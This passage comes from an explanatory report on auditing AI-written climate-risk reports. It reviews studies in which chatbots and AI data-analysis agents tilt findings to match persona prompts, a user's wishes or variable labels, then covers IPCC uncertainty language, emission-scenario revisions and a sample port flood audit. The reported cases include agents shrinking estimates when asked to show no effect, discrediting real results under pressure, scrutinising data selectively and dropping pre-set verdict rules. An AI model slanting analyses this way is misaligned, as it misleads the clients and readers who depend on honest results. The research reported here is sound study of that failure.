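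None of the models shifted to false balance. On climate, strong scepticism from the user made Llama use almost three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. Qwen also asserted it somewhat more, in a softer tone, and Mistral's answers hardly changed. Cheon then examined the models' internal activity and found that a simple classifier could always tell a neutral user from a strongly sceptical one in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time in Mistral. Mistral may have looked steady because it barely detected the user's scepticism. Over five increasingly sceptical turns, Mistral's answers did start to change, and Llama corrected climate myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly.

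These results seem to contradict the UNESCO and UCL ones, but the tests differ. Cheon's user expressed doubt while asking a question, whereas the UNESCO and UCL researchers rejected an answer the model had already given. A model could easily handle the first situation well and the second badly. Cheon's models are also small and old by current standards. The main measure was a count of certain words and phrases, because scores from a judge that graded whole answers from 0 to 3 barely changed.

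The evidence that models produce false balance is weaker than it looks. Kunkel and colleagues list false balance among the known problems and cite Zhao and colleagues (2026), but the paper in their reference list is about security weaknesses in tools that optimise prompts. They may have meant a different paper. For now, false balance is something to check for in an AI-written report, but there is little basis for saying how often it occurs.

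### Slant that follows the user's identity

A user can change a model's answers without disputing them. The campaign group Global Witness tested chatbots' climate answers using two user personas. The news site The Nerve reports that answers varied widely with what the chatbot knew about the user, and that users who had expressed doubts about vaccines and Covid-19 received climate denial content. Grok called people at a UN climate conference "globalist parasites" and falsified entire studies. A test with two personas can show that such answers occur, but it can't reliably show how often. Global Witness also campaigns on climate, so it had reason to highlight the worst examples.

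Kunkel and colleagues tested how models' answers about the environment change when either the user or the model is given a professional role. They told three models "I am a..." followed by one of six roles, and tracked the answers on two scales from 0 to 10, one for emotional concern about the environment and one for beliefs about it. The average shift, measured as a distance across both scales, was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also assigned the roles to the models ("You are a..."). The role of an environmental NGO employee moved all three models towards greater concern, while that of an economically liberal politician tended to move them the other way.

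Many AI products now store facts about their users or let them write permanent instructions. So a port's finance director and an environmental campaigner could ask the same system the same question and get different answers, even if neither is trying to influence it.

### Evidence that models overstate climate risk

The main evidence for overstatement is Tamang's *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (2025). Tamang took statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 *Synthesis Report*, which gives a confidence level for each one, and asked GPT models to rate their own confidence in them. The models generally gave higher ratings than the IPCC, and the difference grew when Tamang told them to act as a climate scientist. Tamang and Zheng published the research in *Public Understanding of Science* in 2026.

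People often begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert, presumably hoping for more careful answers. But in Tamang's test, the scientist role made the models' answers less faithful to what the experts had concluded.

"Hotter" is slightly misleading, though, because Tamang measured confidence in a statement, not the size of the predicted impact. A model could be too confident that floods will become more common and still put the increase at the bottom of the published range. A simpler explanation is general overconfidence, which is plausible because *ClimateX* (2023) found that older models also put too much confidence in statements the IPCC had rated as low or medium confidence. If every statement describes an impact, a model that is overconfident about everything will look like one that exaggerates climate risk. A fair check would include equally uncertain statements that are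 reassuring.

*Greener Than Humans?* provides weaker evidence of the same lean. Of the 31 models, 19 scored above the German average for both environmental concern and beliefs, and only four scored below it on both. Most differences were modest, with 22 models within one standard deviation of the survey result. The German average also isn't a standard of scientific accuracy. For example, the survey asks whether respondents are angry that Germany is missing its climate targets. Answering yes expresses an attitude, which may affect the tone of a report, but it isn't a factual error.

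### Why the direction is hard to predict

Kunkel and colleagues also asked the models what a tonne of CO₂ emissions costs society. Most models gave figures between 50 and 200 euros, below the German Environment Agency's 2024 estimate of 300 euros. Someone who had seen only the models' answers to the attitude questions, which were mostly greener than the public's, would probably have expected estimates above the agency's. The comparison is rough, because the agency's figure depends on how much weight it gives to future harm, and Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the money questions.

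Policy advice may lean towards understatement too. Kunkel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by van der Ven and others, who found that chatbots favoured incremental, technical solutions and avoided assigning responsibility to powerful economic actors. In 2024, Global Witness similarly found that some chatbots failed to reflect fossil fuel companies' part in the climate crisis. How ambitious a policy should be is partly a value judgement, so a preference for small steps isn't an error in the way a wrong sea level figure is. But a report can describe a risk accurately and still recommend measures far too small for it.

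The choice of model also matters. Tamang's doctoral thesis, *Climate in the Machine* (2025), compares the models that overestimated with one that did not. Lechtenboerger, Pataranutaporn and Maes tested eight commercial models in *EcoEval* and found substantial differences in sycophancy, attitudes to climate policy and willingness to write misinformation.

An auditor therefore can't tell which way a report is slanted just from knowing that a language model wrote it. The same model might overstate the certainty of a flood projection because its instructions call it a climate scientist, then abandon the projection because the client objects, so the audit has to check for both kinds of error.

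## How instructions to an AI analyst change its conclusions

An AI analyst produces its own findings by choosing how to analyse the data, so an instruction can affect its conclusions in more places than a user's objection can affect a chatbot that only has to keep repeating established facts about the climate. Several research teams have measured this by running the same agents many times on the same data and question, changing only the surrounding wording. The experiments covered subjects such as immigration, coffee and hospital prices, but none used climate data. They show how an instruction can slant an analysis, but the size of the effect could be different for flood or temperature records.

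### The human baseline

People also reach different conclusions from the same data. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams estimate how immigration affects support for social policy, using data that Alizadeh and colleagues reused. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau (2026) then compared the estimates with the researchers' own views on immigration. Anti-immigration researchers tended to find that immigration erodes support for the welfare state, and pro-immigration researchers tended to find the opposite.

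Anti-immigration and pro-immigration teams made different but defensible choices. Anti-immigration teams more often measured the number of immigrants already living in a country (the stock) and used a narrower set of countries. Pro-immigration teams more often measured arrivals (the flow) across a broader set of countries, or combined the survey's questions into a single scale.

The size of the gap depends on how the teams are grouped. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, sorted 42 teams by whether they expected the hypothesis to hold. The two sides' estimates differed by an average of 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. Outliers can easily affect such an average, and one anti-immigration analysis reported an effect of −0.35. Alizadeh and colleagues instead sorted the teams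 by their attitude to immigration policy and compared the most opposed third with the middle third. Significantly negative estimates made up 28% of the most opposed group's results and 25% of the middle group's. In each group, 2 of 24 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

Nobody can randomly assign political beliefs to human researchers, so differences in training or discipline might explain part of the gap in their conclusions. With an AI analyst, the experimenter can assign the belief and hold everything else fixed.

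### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues did this with *persona prompts*, instructions that give a model a role or a prior belief before it starts work. They picked four questions scientists have disagreed on: how immigration changes attitudes to welfare, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether body mass index depends on the balance between two groups of gut bacteria. For each question they wrote two opposing personas and gave each one to 20 agents, all Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4.6. Each agent worked through ten rounds of ten specifications, able to see its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 as its headline finding. In the prompts, the researchers asked for a rigorous analysis but not for any particular result.

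The opposing personas reached different conclusions on all four questions. For immigration, the average gap was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. That percentage is only as reliable as the human figure, but a further test supports the basic finding. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with people's attitudes. The personas still differed by 0.008, so the choice of analysis can create a disagreement with no basis in the data.

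The two sides' results also differed more among agents than among human researchers, relative to the uncertainty in their estimates. A *z-score* is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a score beyond about 2 in either direction conventionally counts as statistically significant. The two sides' average z-scores differed by 0.6 among human researchers and by 5.7 among agents.

Miao and colleagues describe their prompts as stating only a belief, but the immigration prompts also told the agent that it approached data analysis from this perspective and trusted its own judgement about which findings were credible. Each round began with an instruction to recall that perspective. The task instructions also required the agents to vary their methods widely, and mentioned that different control variables can reverse the sign of a result. The experiment therefore shows how a strong, repeated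 persona affects an agent with a lot of freedom. A client's passing remark about alarmist flood forecasts might have much less effect.

Because the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. It was close to zero in the first round on all four questions. It grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when they chose their headline findings. On immigration, the pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flow measures, which tended to give positive results, and were less likely to use stock measures, which tended to give negative ones.

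The logs also show uneven scrutiny. One anti-immigration agent and one pro-immigration agent each ran simple regressions and got small, mostly negative estimates. The first agent accepted them as consistent evidence. The second suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimates, and decided to track changes within each country instead. That is a good reason to change a model, and across all the logged analyses this change made the second agent's preferred positive result less likely. But the agent only looked for a problem because it didn't expect the result, and the effect of such selective scrutiny accumulates over 100 specifications.

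A complete run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Someone who disliked the first result could run 50 more analyses for less than $100.

### Why the reports passed review

Most of these analyses looked sound. A separate AI reviewer, Codex running GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 headline analyses (86%), and Miao and colleagues used only those 137 to calculate the gaps between personas. Opposing personas had similar pass rates. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged a sample of 40. Each analysis had three reviewers, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

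The pass rates are weaker evidence of quality than they seem. Before the review, another AI agent checked each analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary, so the 86% doesn't describe the analysts' raw output. The reviewers saw a structured summary of the chosen specification, but not the code or the other 99 results. They judged whether a competent researcher could defend that specification, which is a low bar.

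The reviewers also often disagreed. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would also agree about 70% of the time. Miao and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less sensitive to high pass rates, by which they call the agreement moderate. The safest reading is that both sides' analyses look acceptable to a trained reader. A reviewer who sees one acceptable specification can't know whether the agent chose it for its result. Miao and colleagues try to address this with the *m-value*, the share of defensible analyses with results at least as extreme as the reported one.

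### A belief that changed little and a request that changed the verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues also gave agents an anti-immigration belief, but in their study it had almost no effect on the results. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both Claude Code and Codex. "Supported" verdicts rose from 2 in 20 to 5 in 20 for Claude Code and from 3 in 20 to 4 in 20 for Codex.

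Both increases could easily be due to chance. But with only 20 runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a real change, and a true rise from 10% to 25% would matter to anyone relying on the verdicts. The evidence against a change is stronger for the estimates, which hardly moved.

The belief appeared to affect how the agents worked. Claude Code included more countries and used simpler models, while Codex kept roughly the same countries and used more complex models. These changes didn't resemble the choices that separate anti-immigration researchers from neutral ones, and they didn't push the estimates in a consistent direction.

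Directly requesting supporting results had a much larger effect than stating a belief. The request raised Claude Code's "supported" verdicts from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, but the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. The same request raised Codex's "supported" verdicts from 3 in 20 to 5 in 20.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to plans that left out a verdict rule, but their counts suggest that having a rule gave little protection. None of Claude Code's 11 neutral runs with a rule in the plan ended in "supported". Under the request for supporting results, 8 of the 20 plans contained a rule, but 18 of the 20 runs ended in "supported", including at least 6 of the 8 with a rule. Some of these runs loosened their criteria, and only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10. A rule written in advance is useful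 only if someone checks that the conclusion follows it.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two studies used similar survey data and asked nearly the same question, but they gave their agents very different amounts of freedom.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6; Codex with GPT-5.4 as a check | Claude Code with Opus 4.7; Codex with GPT-5.5 |
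| Stated belief | A paragraph, with a reminder every round | One sentence |
| Comparison | Anti-immigration against pro-immigration | Anti-immigration against no stated belief |
| Order of work | Ten rounds, each informed by earlier results | A written plan first, then the analysis |
| Other guidance | Vary the methods widely | Don't tune the results; an earlier study found no general effect |
| Survey questions used | Any of the six, or a combination | All six |
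| Main measure | One specification chosen from 100 | All the estimates in a run, and the verdict |

The order of work is probably the most important difference. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the gap was near zero in the first round, before the agents had any results to react to. Alizadeh and colleagues had their agents write a complete plan at that stage and told them to carry it out as written, so these agents may have stopped making choices at the point where those in the Miao experiment began to diverge.

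The main measures would also give different results even if the agents behaved identically. A headline finding includes the effect of an agent favouring one estimate, which an average over every estimate in a run hides. Comparing two opposing beliefs should show a larger gap than comparing one belief with none.

The choice of agent looks like a weaker explanation, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they replaced Claude Code with Codex. Gaps also remained when they fixed the immigration measure and the outcome in advance, so the freedom to choose what to measure can't fully explain them. However, the two studies used different versions of the underlying models, and nobody has changed the other features one at a time. Bertran and colleagues had earlier shifted AI analysts' conclusions on three datasets, which suggests that the resistance Alizadeh and colleagues observed can't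 be relied on.

### Asking for no effect

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested the instruction closest to understating climate risk, a request to find no effect, which neither immigration study tested. It used invented price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. The mergers gradually raised prices by 7–10% in three of six departments and had no effect in the other three. By the end of the data, the average rise across all six departments was 4.17%. A sound analysis that averaged over the whole period after the mergers would give about 2%, because the increases took months to build up.

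Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models that could run their own code. In one version of the prompt, the user asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they don't. Allen and Peterson collected 2,160 responses, half of them for the same data relabelled as shops and revenue.

When the user wanted to show no price rise, the estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 shrank strongly towards zero. These models were among the newest tested and among the most accurate under the neutral prompt. This distortion is more serious than a slanted verdict, because a reader who ignored the prose and looked only at the reported effect would still be misled.

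Allen and Peterson suggest that capability itself could be the cause, because a model that recognises more ways to analyse the data and infers the user's wishes more accurately can comply more easily. This is plausible but not well established. Fourteen models from four companies are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones. Their measure of compliance is also unreliable when a model's neutral estimate is close to zero, because it divides the change in the estimate by that neutral estimate.

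Like many climate risks, the effect of the invented mergers built up slowly and appeared only in some places, so averaging over all departments and dates made it look smaller. An analyst who wanted to show that flooding hadn't increased could average sheltered stretches of coast with exposed ones, or early decades with recent ones, and could probably defend each choice.

### Asking for harsh criticism

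A client who asks an AI model to harshly criticize the evidence may get a report that understates a risk, even without asking for a low estimate. Balani and Panda (2026) tested this in *Reporting Under Pressure* by combining four instructions with four summaries of statistical results and collecting 30 responses for each combination, 480 in all.

The first summary described a real effect. The second described a *confounded* result, an apparent effect with another explanation, in this case the length of the responses being compared. The third described a study that found no effect despite being large enough to detect one. The last described a study too small to settle the question. Each instruction was to describe the results neutrally, be completely honest, make the strongest case that the results were meaningful, or criticize them brutally.

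An AI judge compared each response with the correct interpretation. It recorded separately whether the factual conclusion was wrong and whether the tone was slanted. The table gives both percentages, with factual errors first.

| Results in the summary | Neutral | Honest | Find support | Brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
| Confounded result | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
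| No effect, large study | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
| No clear effect, small study | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

When told to be brutally critical, the model wrongly discredited a real effect in 29 of 30 responses (97%, top row). This is the closest laboratory parallel to a report that downplays a well-supported climate risk. The model questioned the sample size, the suspiciously similar effects across different tasks, and the use of the same AI model as a judge, then concluded that the finding might not be trustworthy, all without inventing a null result. A report on sea-level rise could similarly make a solid projection seem worthless by listing real limitations of tide gauges and ice-sheet models.

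The model was harder to push towards exaggeration. When Balani and Panda asked it for the strongest supporting case, it didn't present the confounded result or the large null study as a real effect. It failed every time on the small study, which was too small to show whether there was an effect. Unexpectedly, it usually described that study as credible evidence of no effect, rather than claiming one.

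In the row for the confounded result, the 0% under the instruction to find support shows resistance to pressure. The 0% under brutal criticism doesn't, because a harsh critic is correct to dismiss a confounded result.

The instructions changed the tone of responses much more often than the facts. On the confounded result, the critical instruction slanted the tone of 83% of responses but changed none of the conclusions. On the large null study, the request for support slanted the tone of 90% of responses and caused no factual errors. A slanted tone can still mislead a reader who skims the summary, but an editor can fix it without redoing the analysis.

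The line between fact and tone isn't always clear in these results. Balani and Panda define a tone-only shift as slanted language around an essentially correct conclusion. For brutal criticism of the real effect, their judge applied that label to all 30 responses but also marked 29 as factually wrong. The two labels contradict each other, so the judge was probably using "tone-only" for any slanted language. A human expert might also have accepted some of the model's doubts as fair caution.

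The experiment tested a single model, which Balani and Panda don't name, on one synthetic summary for each pattern. The model never had access to raw data. Thirty responses to the same summary show that the behaviour is repeatable, but not that it would occur with a different study or model.

### What models refuse to do

Models refuse some blatant requests for a particular result. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (Asher et al., 2026) tested two coding agents on data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to the summary by Balani and Panda, the agents refused plain requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But they complied with some indirect requests and searched systematically through specifications. The estimates grew most where the research design left the most choices open.

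Refusals are therefore a weak safeguard, since the people most likely to want a distorted result can try another wording. Asher and colleagues also pressed models only to find an effect. A request to show *no* effect might seem less like misconduct, because warnings about research ethics usually concern invented findings rather than hidden ones. This is speculation, and Allen and Peterson's results only partly support it. Their models complied with requests for no effect, but requests for a price rise also tended to inflate the estimates.

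### Slant that enters with the data

Instructions can affect a study before the statistical analysis begins. Researchers often use a language model to label text, for example to mark which of 10,000 news stories blame a flood on climate change, and then analyse the labels as data. Baumann and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. Balani and Panda report that the choice of model and the wording of the prompt changed the labels enough to reverse statistical conclusions. The errors included false effects, missed effects, effects in the wrong direction and effects of the wrong size. Rerunning only the final analysis would reproduce all of these errors, because they come from labels already in the dataset.

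Even the name of a variable can change the result. Yang (*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, 2026) gave four agents 20,000 synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Yang kept the numbers and the task the same but labelled the exposure as alcohol, a Covid-19 vaccine or "X". All four agents had previously rated alcohol as the most likely cause and the vaccine as the least likely.

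The exposure in the data was harmful. An analysis that adjusted for people's characteristics before the exposure would find that the exposure raised the odds of cancer by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. Adjusting for medical visits and medication after the exposure would hide part of the harm, because the exposure can affect those too. Three of the four agents consistently found the harm when the exposure was labeled alcohol but usually missed it when it was labeled a vaccine. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the flawed adjustment in 6% of its alcohol runs and 66% of its vaccine runs.

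Good evidence makes it unlikely that vaccines cause throat cancer, and a careful analyst should want stronger proof of a surprising claim than of an expected one. This is a reasonable defence of the behaviour, but it would only justify drawing a more cautious conclusion and wouldn't justify doing a worse analysis.

The agents might have had a principled reason to adjust for later medical visits in vaccine studies. Yang tested this defence with a second dataset that had no real harm, where the flawed adjustment made harm appear. If the agents had such a reason, they should have kept adjusting in the vaccine runs. Instead, GLM-5.2 chose the flawed adjustment in 20% of alcohol runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 12%, and neither chose it in any vaccine run. Both were more likely to use it when the result matched their prior expectations. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it under both labels this time, so the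 evidence against that model is weaker.

GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the flawed adjustment in either dataset, but in a separate task it was somewhat more inclined to find election fraud when the data was labeled as coming from Venezuela rather than the United States. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models without a persona didn't reproduce human-like motivated reasoning in four political studies. This seems to conflict with Yang's main result, though Yang notes that models in the replication research had much less freedom over the analysis.

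Climate data also have strong associations. A neutral instruction won't stop an AI analyst from treating a column called "sea level" differently from one called "X". The models that overrate confidence in climate impacts might accept a weak trend too readily, and an agent that expected little change could make the opposite mistake.

More precise instructions helped, at least with GLM-5.2, the only agent Yang tested this way. In the original task, GLM-5.2 found the harm in every alcohol run but in only 12% of vaccine runs. Specifying in the prompt that the question was about the total effect of the exposure raised the vaccine figure to 28%. Adding that the medical visits and medication came after the exposure raised it to 46%, so more than half of the vaccine runs still missed the harm.

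## Setting the standard and measuring departures from it

Precise instructions reduce slant but don't remove it, so someone still has to audit the finished report. Before reading it closely, the auditor should write down a *reference standard*, the evidence they will use to judge whether the report is slanted. The standard should name the documents and their edition, the emissions scenario, the year, and the considerations a fair report would have to mention. An auditor who reads the report first can easily pick a standard that confirms their first impression, much as an AI analyst can pick a specification after seeing its result.

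To illustrate the steps, suppose a port authority wants to build a container terminal that will last until 2100, and it asks an AI system for a flood-risk report. The system searches the literature, analyses the port's tide-gauge record and writes 40 pages. In its summary, it advises the port to plan for 0.30 m of sea-level rise by 2100, calling this "the expected rise". Like the IPCC, it measures the rise from the 1995–2014 average, but it doesn't name an emissions scenario. The ground under the port is neither rising nor sinking.

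### What the IPCC's terms mean

IPCC authors express uncertainty in *calibrated language*, a fixed vocabulary with two scales, which O’Reilly (2022) describes in *Uncertainty*. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by weighing how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
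|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or that experts disagree, not that the statement is probably false. A report that leaves out every low-confidence finding will therefore miss some of the most serious possible outcomes, such as a sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100.

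The two scales often appear together. For example, the IPCC has medium confidence in its likely range of 0.44–0.76 m of sea level rise under intermediate emissions. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so the chance that the true figure falls outside the range could be as high as one in three. "Seas will rise by 0.44–0.76 m" overstates what the IPCC knows, even though both numbers are correct.

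### Chapters or summaries

The IPCC publishes its findings at several levels of detail. The chapters assess the research, a Technical Summary condenses the chapters, and a much shorter Summary for Policymakers (SPM) goes to governments, which approve it line by line. The chapters are the best standard for numbers because they are closest to the research and contain details that the shorter documents drop. For example, the text of the 2021 SPM gives the range of 0.44–0.76 m but omits the central estimate of 0.56 m, which is in the sea-level chapter. The SPM is more useful for deciding which considerations are material, because its authors and the governments have already selected what decision-makers most need to know.

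Government approval could push the SPM in either direction. Gigafact's *Has the IPCC overestimated climate change impacts?* (2025) argues that approval tends to filter out worst cases that are possible but less certain. At the 2022 session on climate impacts, delegates wanted the SPM to convey urgency without suggesting that the situation was hopeless, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–27 February 2022* (2022).

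*Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, by Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, is the best attempt to measure the result. They matched claims in each Technical Summary with claims in the SPM drawn from it, and claims in the SPM with newspaper coverage. The pairs cover all six IPCC assessments from 1990 to 2023 and ten American and British outlets.

Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* describes how three language models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated each pair on three questions: whether the later document emphasised the more severe end of a reported range, whether it dropped the calibrated terms, and whether it singled out particular scenarios. Scores on the first question ran from −2 to +2, with positive scores for a shift towards severity.

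The average shift from the Technical Summary to the SPM was 4–13% of the maximum possible, depending on the assessment. Newspapers added another 5–9%. These shifts are small, since an average of 13% would result if 26 pairs in 100 scored +1 and the rest scored zero. The shift came mostly from emphasizing larger numbers within the reported ranges, and hardly at all from picking worst-case scenarios. Left- and right-leaning newspapers showed similar patterns.

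Using language models as judges is a weakness. All three judges found a shift in the same direction, but they could share a bias, especially as Tamang found that GPT models assign higher confidence to climate impacts than the IPCC does. Swapping the two documents in each pair would be a good check, because a fair judge's scores should then change sign.

### What the critics concluded

PJ Media (2026), a conservative site, went too far in presenting the study as proof that the IPCC exaggerates bad news, because the summaries stayed inside the ranges the IPCC's own scientists had accepted. Pielke, a longtime critic of the IPCC, is more careful. He calls the findings preliminary, notes that the data weren't yet available, and says the shift requires no misconduct. But he also says the study "comprehensively refutes" the argument that climate scientists understate their findings. Brysse and colleagues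 had made that argument in 2013, saying that scientists lean towards caution because they fear being labelled alarmist, and the climate scientist James Hansen had made a similar one about sea level in 2007.

The study can't refute that argument because it compares documents with each other, not with what happened to the climate. Suppose a Technical Summary gives a range of 0.2–0.6 m for sea-level rise, the SPM emphasises 0.6 m, and the sea then rises by 0.7 m. The SPM would have leaned towards severity, but the IPCC would still have understated the rise.

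There is some evidence for this kind of understatement. Gigafact reports that the IPCC's mid-range forecasts have been highly accurate, but that its reports have often understated high-end risks and its early sea-level projections were too low. Gigafact's article is a short fact brief from a climate education group, and past errors don't show that current projections are also too low. Still, both findings can be true. An auditor is safest taking numbers from the chapters, which avoids the shift in the summaries, and requiring a fair report to mention the high-end risks.

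### When the standard changes

The standard can also change while people are using it. The number at the end of each old scenario name gives the extra heating in 2100 in watts per square metre, from the lowest, SSP1-1.9, to the highest, SSP5-8.5. In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues judged SSP5-8.5 emissions implausible and found that many of the old low-emission paths no longer matched what had happened since 2020. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and don't assign probabilities to the new scenarios.

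The final versions came out on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new sets through the same simple climate model. The old scenarios produced 1.5–4.7°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.6–3.3°C for the new ones. The new lowest-warming scenario allows about 310 billion tonnes of CO₂ from 2024 to 2100, while SSP1-1.9 allows about 110 billion.

The fall at the top partly reflects real progress and partly corrects a misunderstanding. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain that RCP8.5, the predecessor of SSP5-8.5, stood at about the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy, although many people wrongly presented it as "business as usual". They estimate that policy and cheaper technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C, less than half of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and a continuation of current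 policies. They calculate that even current policies carry a roughly 2% chance of at least 4°C of warming by 2100, because the climate could turn out to be more sensitive than expected.

On 25 August 2026, the US government proposed amending its Fifth National Climate Assessment, published in 2023, because of the change. The amendment covers RCP8.5, SSP5-8.5 and an older scenario, SRES A2, according to Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026). The central instruction, quoted in SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026), is that agencies should not treat the worst case as "expected, likely, baseline, business-as-usual, central, or policy-relevant".

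Matthew Wielicki, who directs the US Global Change Research Program, defended the proposal in an interview with the Daily Wire. According to Olohan's *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real-World Policy*, he argued that these scenarios began as stress tests for climate models and gradually came to be treated as the expected future. This is largely right, and Hausfather and colleagues say much the same about "business as usual". Wielicki also said that many of the assessment's statements about impacts, perhaps a majority in many chapters, depend on these scenarios, and that planning around an implausible future leads to bad decisions.

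The sea-level scientist Robert Kopp agrees that the scenarios aren't central forecasts but wants the government to withdraw the amendment. Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, points out that the assessment already labels them "Very High" and also uses four lower levels. His main objection is to the words "policy-relevant". Engineers design flood defences for events they don't expect, so an unlikely outcome can still matter for policy. High-emission simulations also show how the climate behaves at 4°C of warming, which the world could reach with lower emissions if natural feedbacks are strong.

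Kopp's argument is stronger on this point, because the government's case shows only that SSP5-8.5 is a poor forecast, not that planners should ignore it as a stress test. But Wielicki's complaint about the impact statements deserves a proper answer, since a "Very High" label on a scenario doesn't help a reader who sees only a damage figure derived from it.

The amendment also treats the two ends of the range differently. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, note that it adds no caveat to the lowest-emissions projections. Kopp cites probabilistic projections that put the chance of exceeding 8.5 watts at 0.5% and the chance of staying below 2.6 watts at 1%, and concludes that the "Very Low" scenario, at 1.9 watts, is even less likely than the "Very High" one. Other projections might rank the two scenarios differently, but warning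 readers about only one of two unlikely extremes is still a slant.

Critics object to the process too. The California Attorney General's Office complains in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* that the proposal doesn't identify who prepared or reviewed it. Kopp wants the government to consider the new scenarios in the next full assessment instead. That would be the normal route, but Pacenza and colleagues report that the administration stopped work on that assessment in April 2025 and dismissed the people drafting it.

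A deep research system may also find false accounts of the change. After the COP31 climate talks, Donald Trump posted that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. Yandell (2026) explains in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’* that this didn't happen. Trump was most likely distorting the scenario update, which came from other scientists.

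An auditor should therefore give the standard a date and judge each report by the evidence available when it was written. A 2023 report that used SSP5-8.5 as its high-end case followed normal practice. Suppose the invented port report dates from November 2026. The IPCC hasn't yet published sea-level projections for the new scenarios, and according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, the next IPCC report is expected in 2028 or 2029. Until then, the old intermediate scenario, SSP2-4.5, is a reasonable benchmark, because Hausfather describes its emissions as roughly similar to those of the new current-policy scenario. Neither scenario is an official "most likely" forecast.

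### When a minority view isn't a distortion

A report can disagree with the standard without being slanted. For example, Minderhoud and Seeger contradicted most earlier coastal studies, but they had measurements to support their correction. A fair report that takes a minority position states the mainstream assessment, explains why it disagrees, and shows how much the disagreement changes the answer. A reader who rejects the argument can then still find the standard figure.

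Even 0.30 m could be right for some ports. The central estimate of sea-level rise by 2100 under SSP2-4.5 is 0.56 m, measured from about 2005, the middle of the IPCC's baseline period. If the land beneath a port rises by 2.7 mm a year, it will rise about 0.26 m over those 95 years, and the water will rise by only 0.30 m relative to the quay. Parts of Scandinavia and Alaska are rising at least that fast. But the invented port's ground is stable, and its report contains no justification for the lower figure.

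Openness doesn't make an argument correct. The Grok 3 paper clearly stated its disagreement with the IPCC, but its carbon arithmetic was wrong.

### Measuring the port's figure

The auditor can express how far a figure departs from the standard with a simple signed measure:

departure = (reported figure − central estimate) ÷ (distance from the central estimate to the end of the likely range on the same side)

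For the invented port report, using SSP2-4.5, this gives:

(0.30 − 0.56) ÷ (0.56 − 0.44) = −0.26 ÷ 0.12 ≈ −2.2

A score between −1 and +1 is within the likely range. The port's figure is well outside it, at 2.2 lower half-ranges below the central estimate. A report that erred in the other direction, giving 1.01 m as the expected rise, would score (1.01 − 0.56) ÷ (0.76 − 0.56), or about +2.3. The denominators differ because the IPCC's range extends further above the central estimate than below it.

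The port report doesn't name a scenario, so the auditor should try the others. The table uses the IPCC's 2021 estimates for the global average.

| Emissions scenario | Central estimate (m) | Likely range (m) | Departure of 0.30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (SSP1-1.9) | 0.38 | 0.28–0.55 | −0.8 |
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 0.44 | 0.32–0.62 | −1.2 |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 0.56 | 0.44–0.76 | −2.2 |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 0.68 | 0.55–0.90 | −2.9 |
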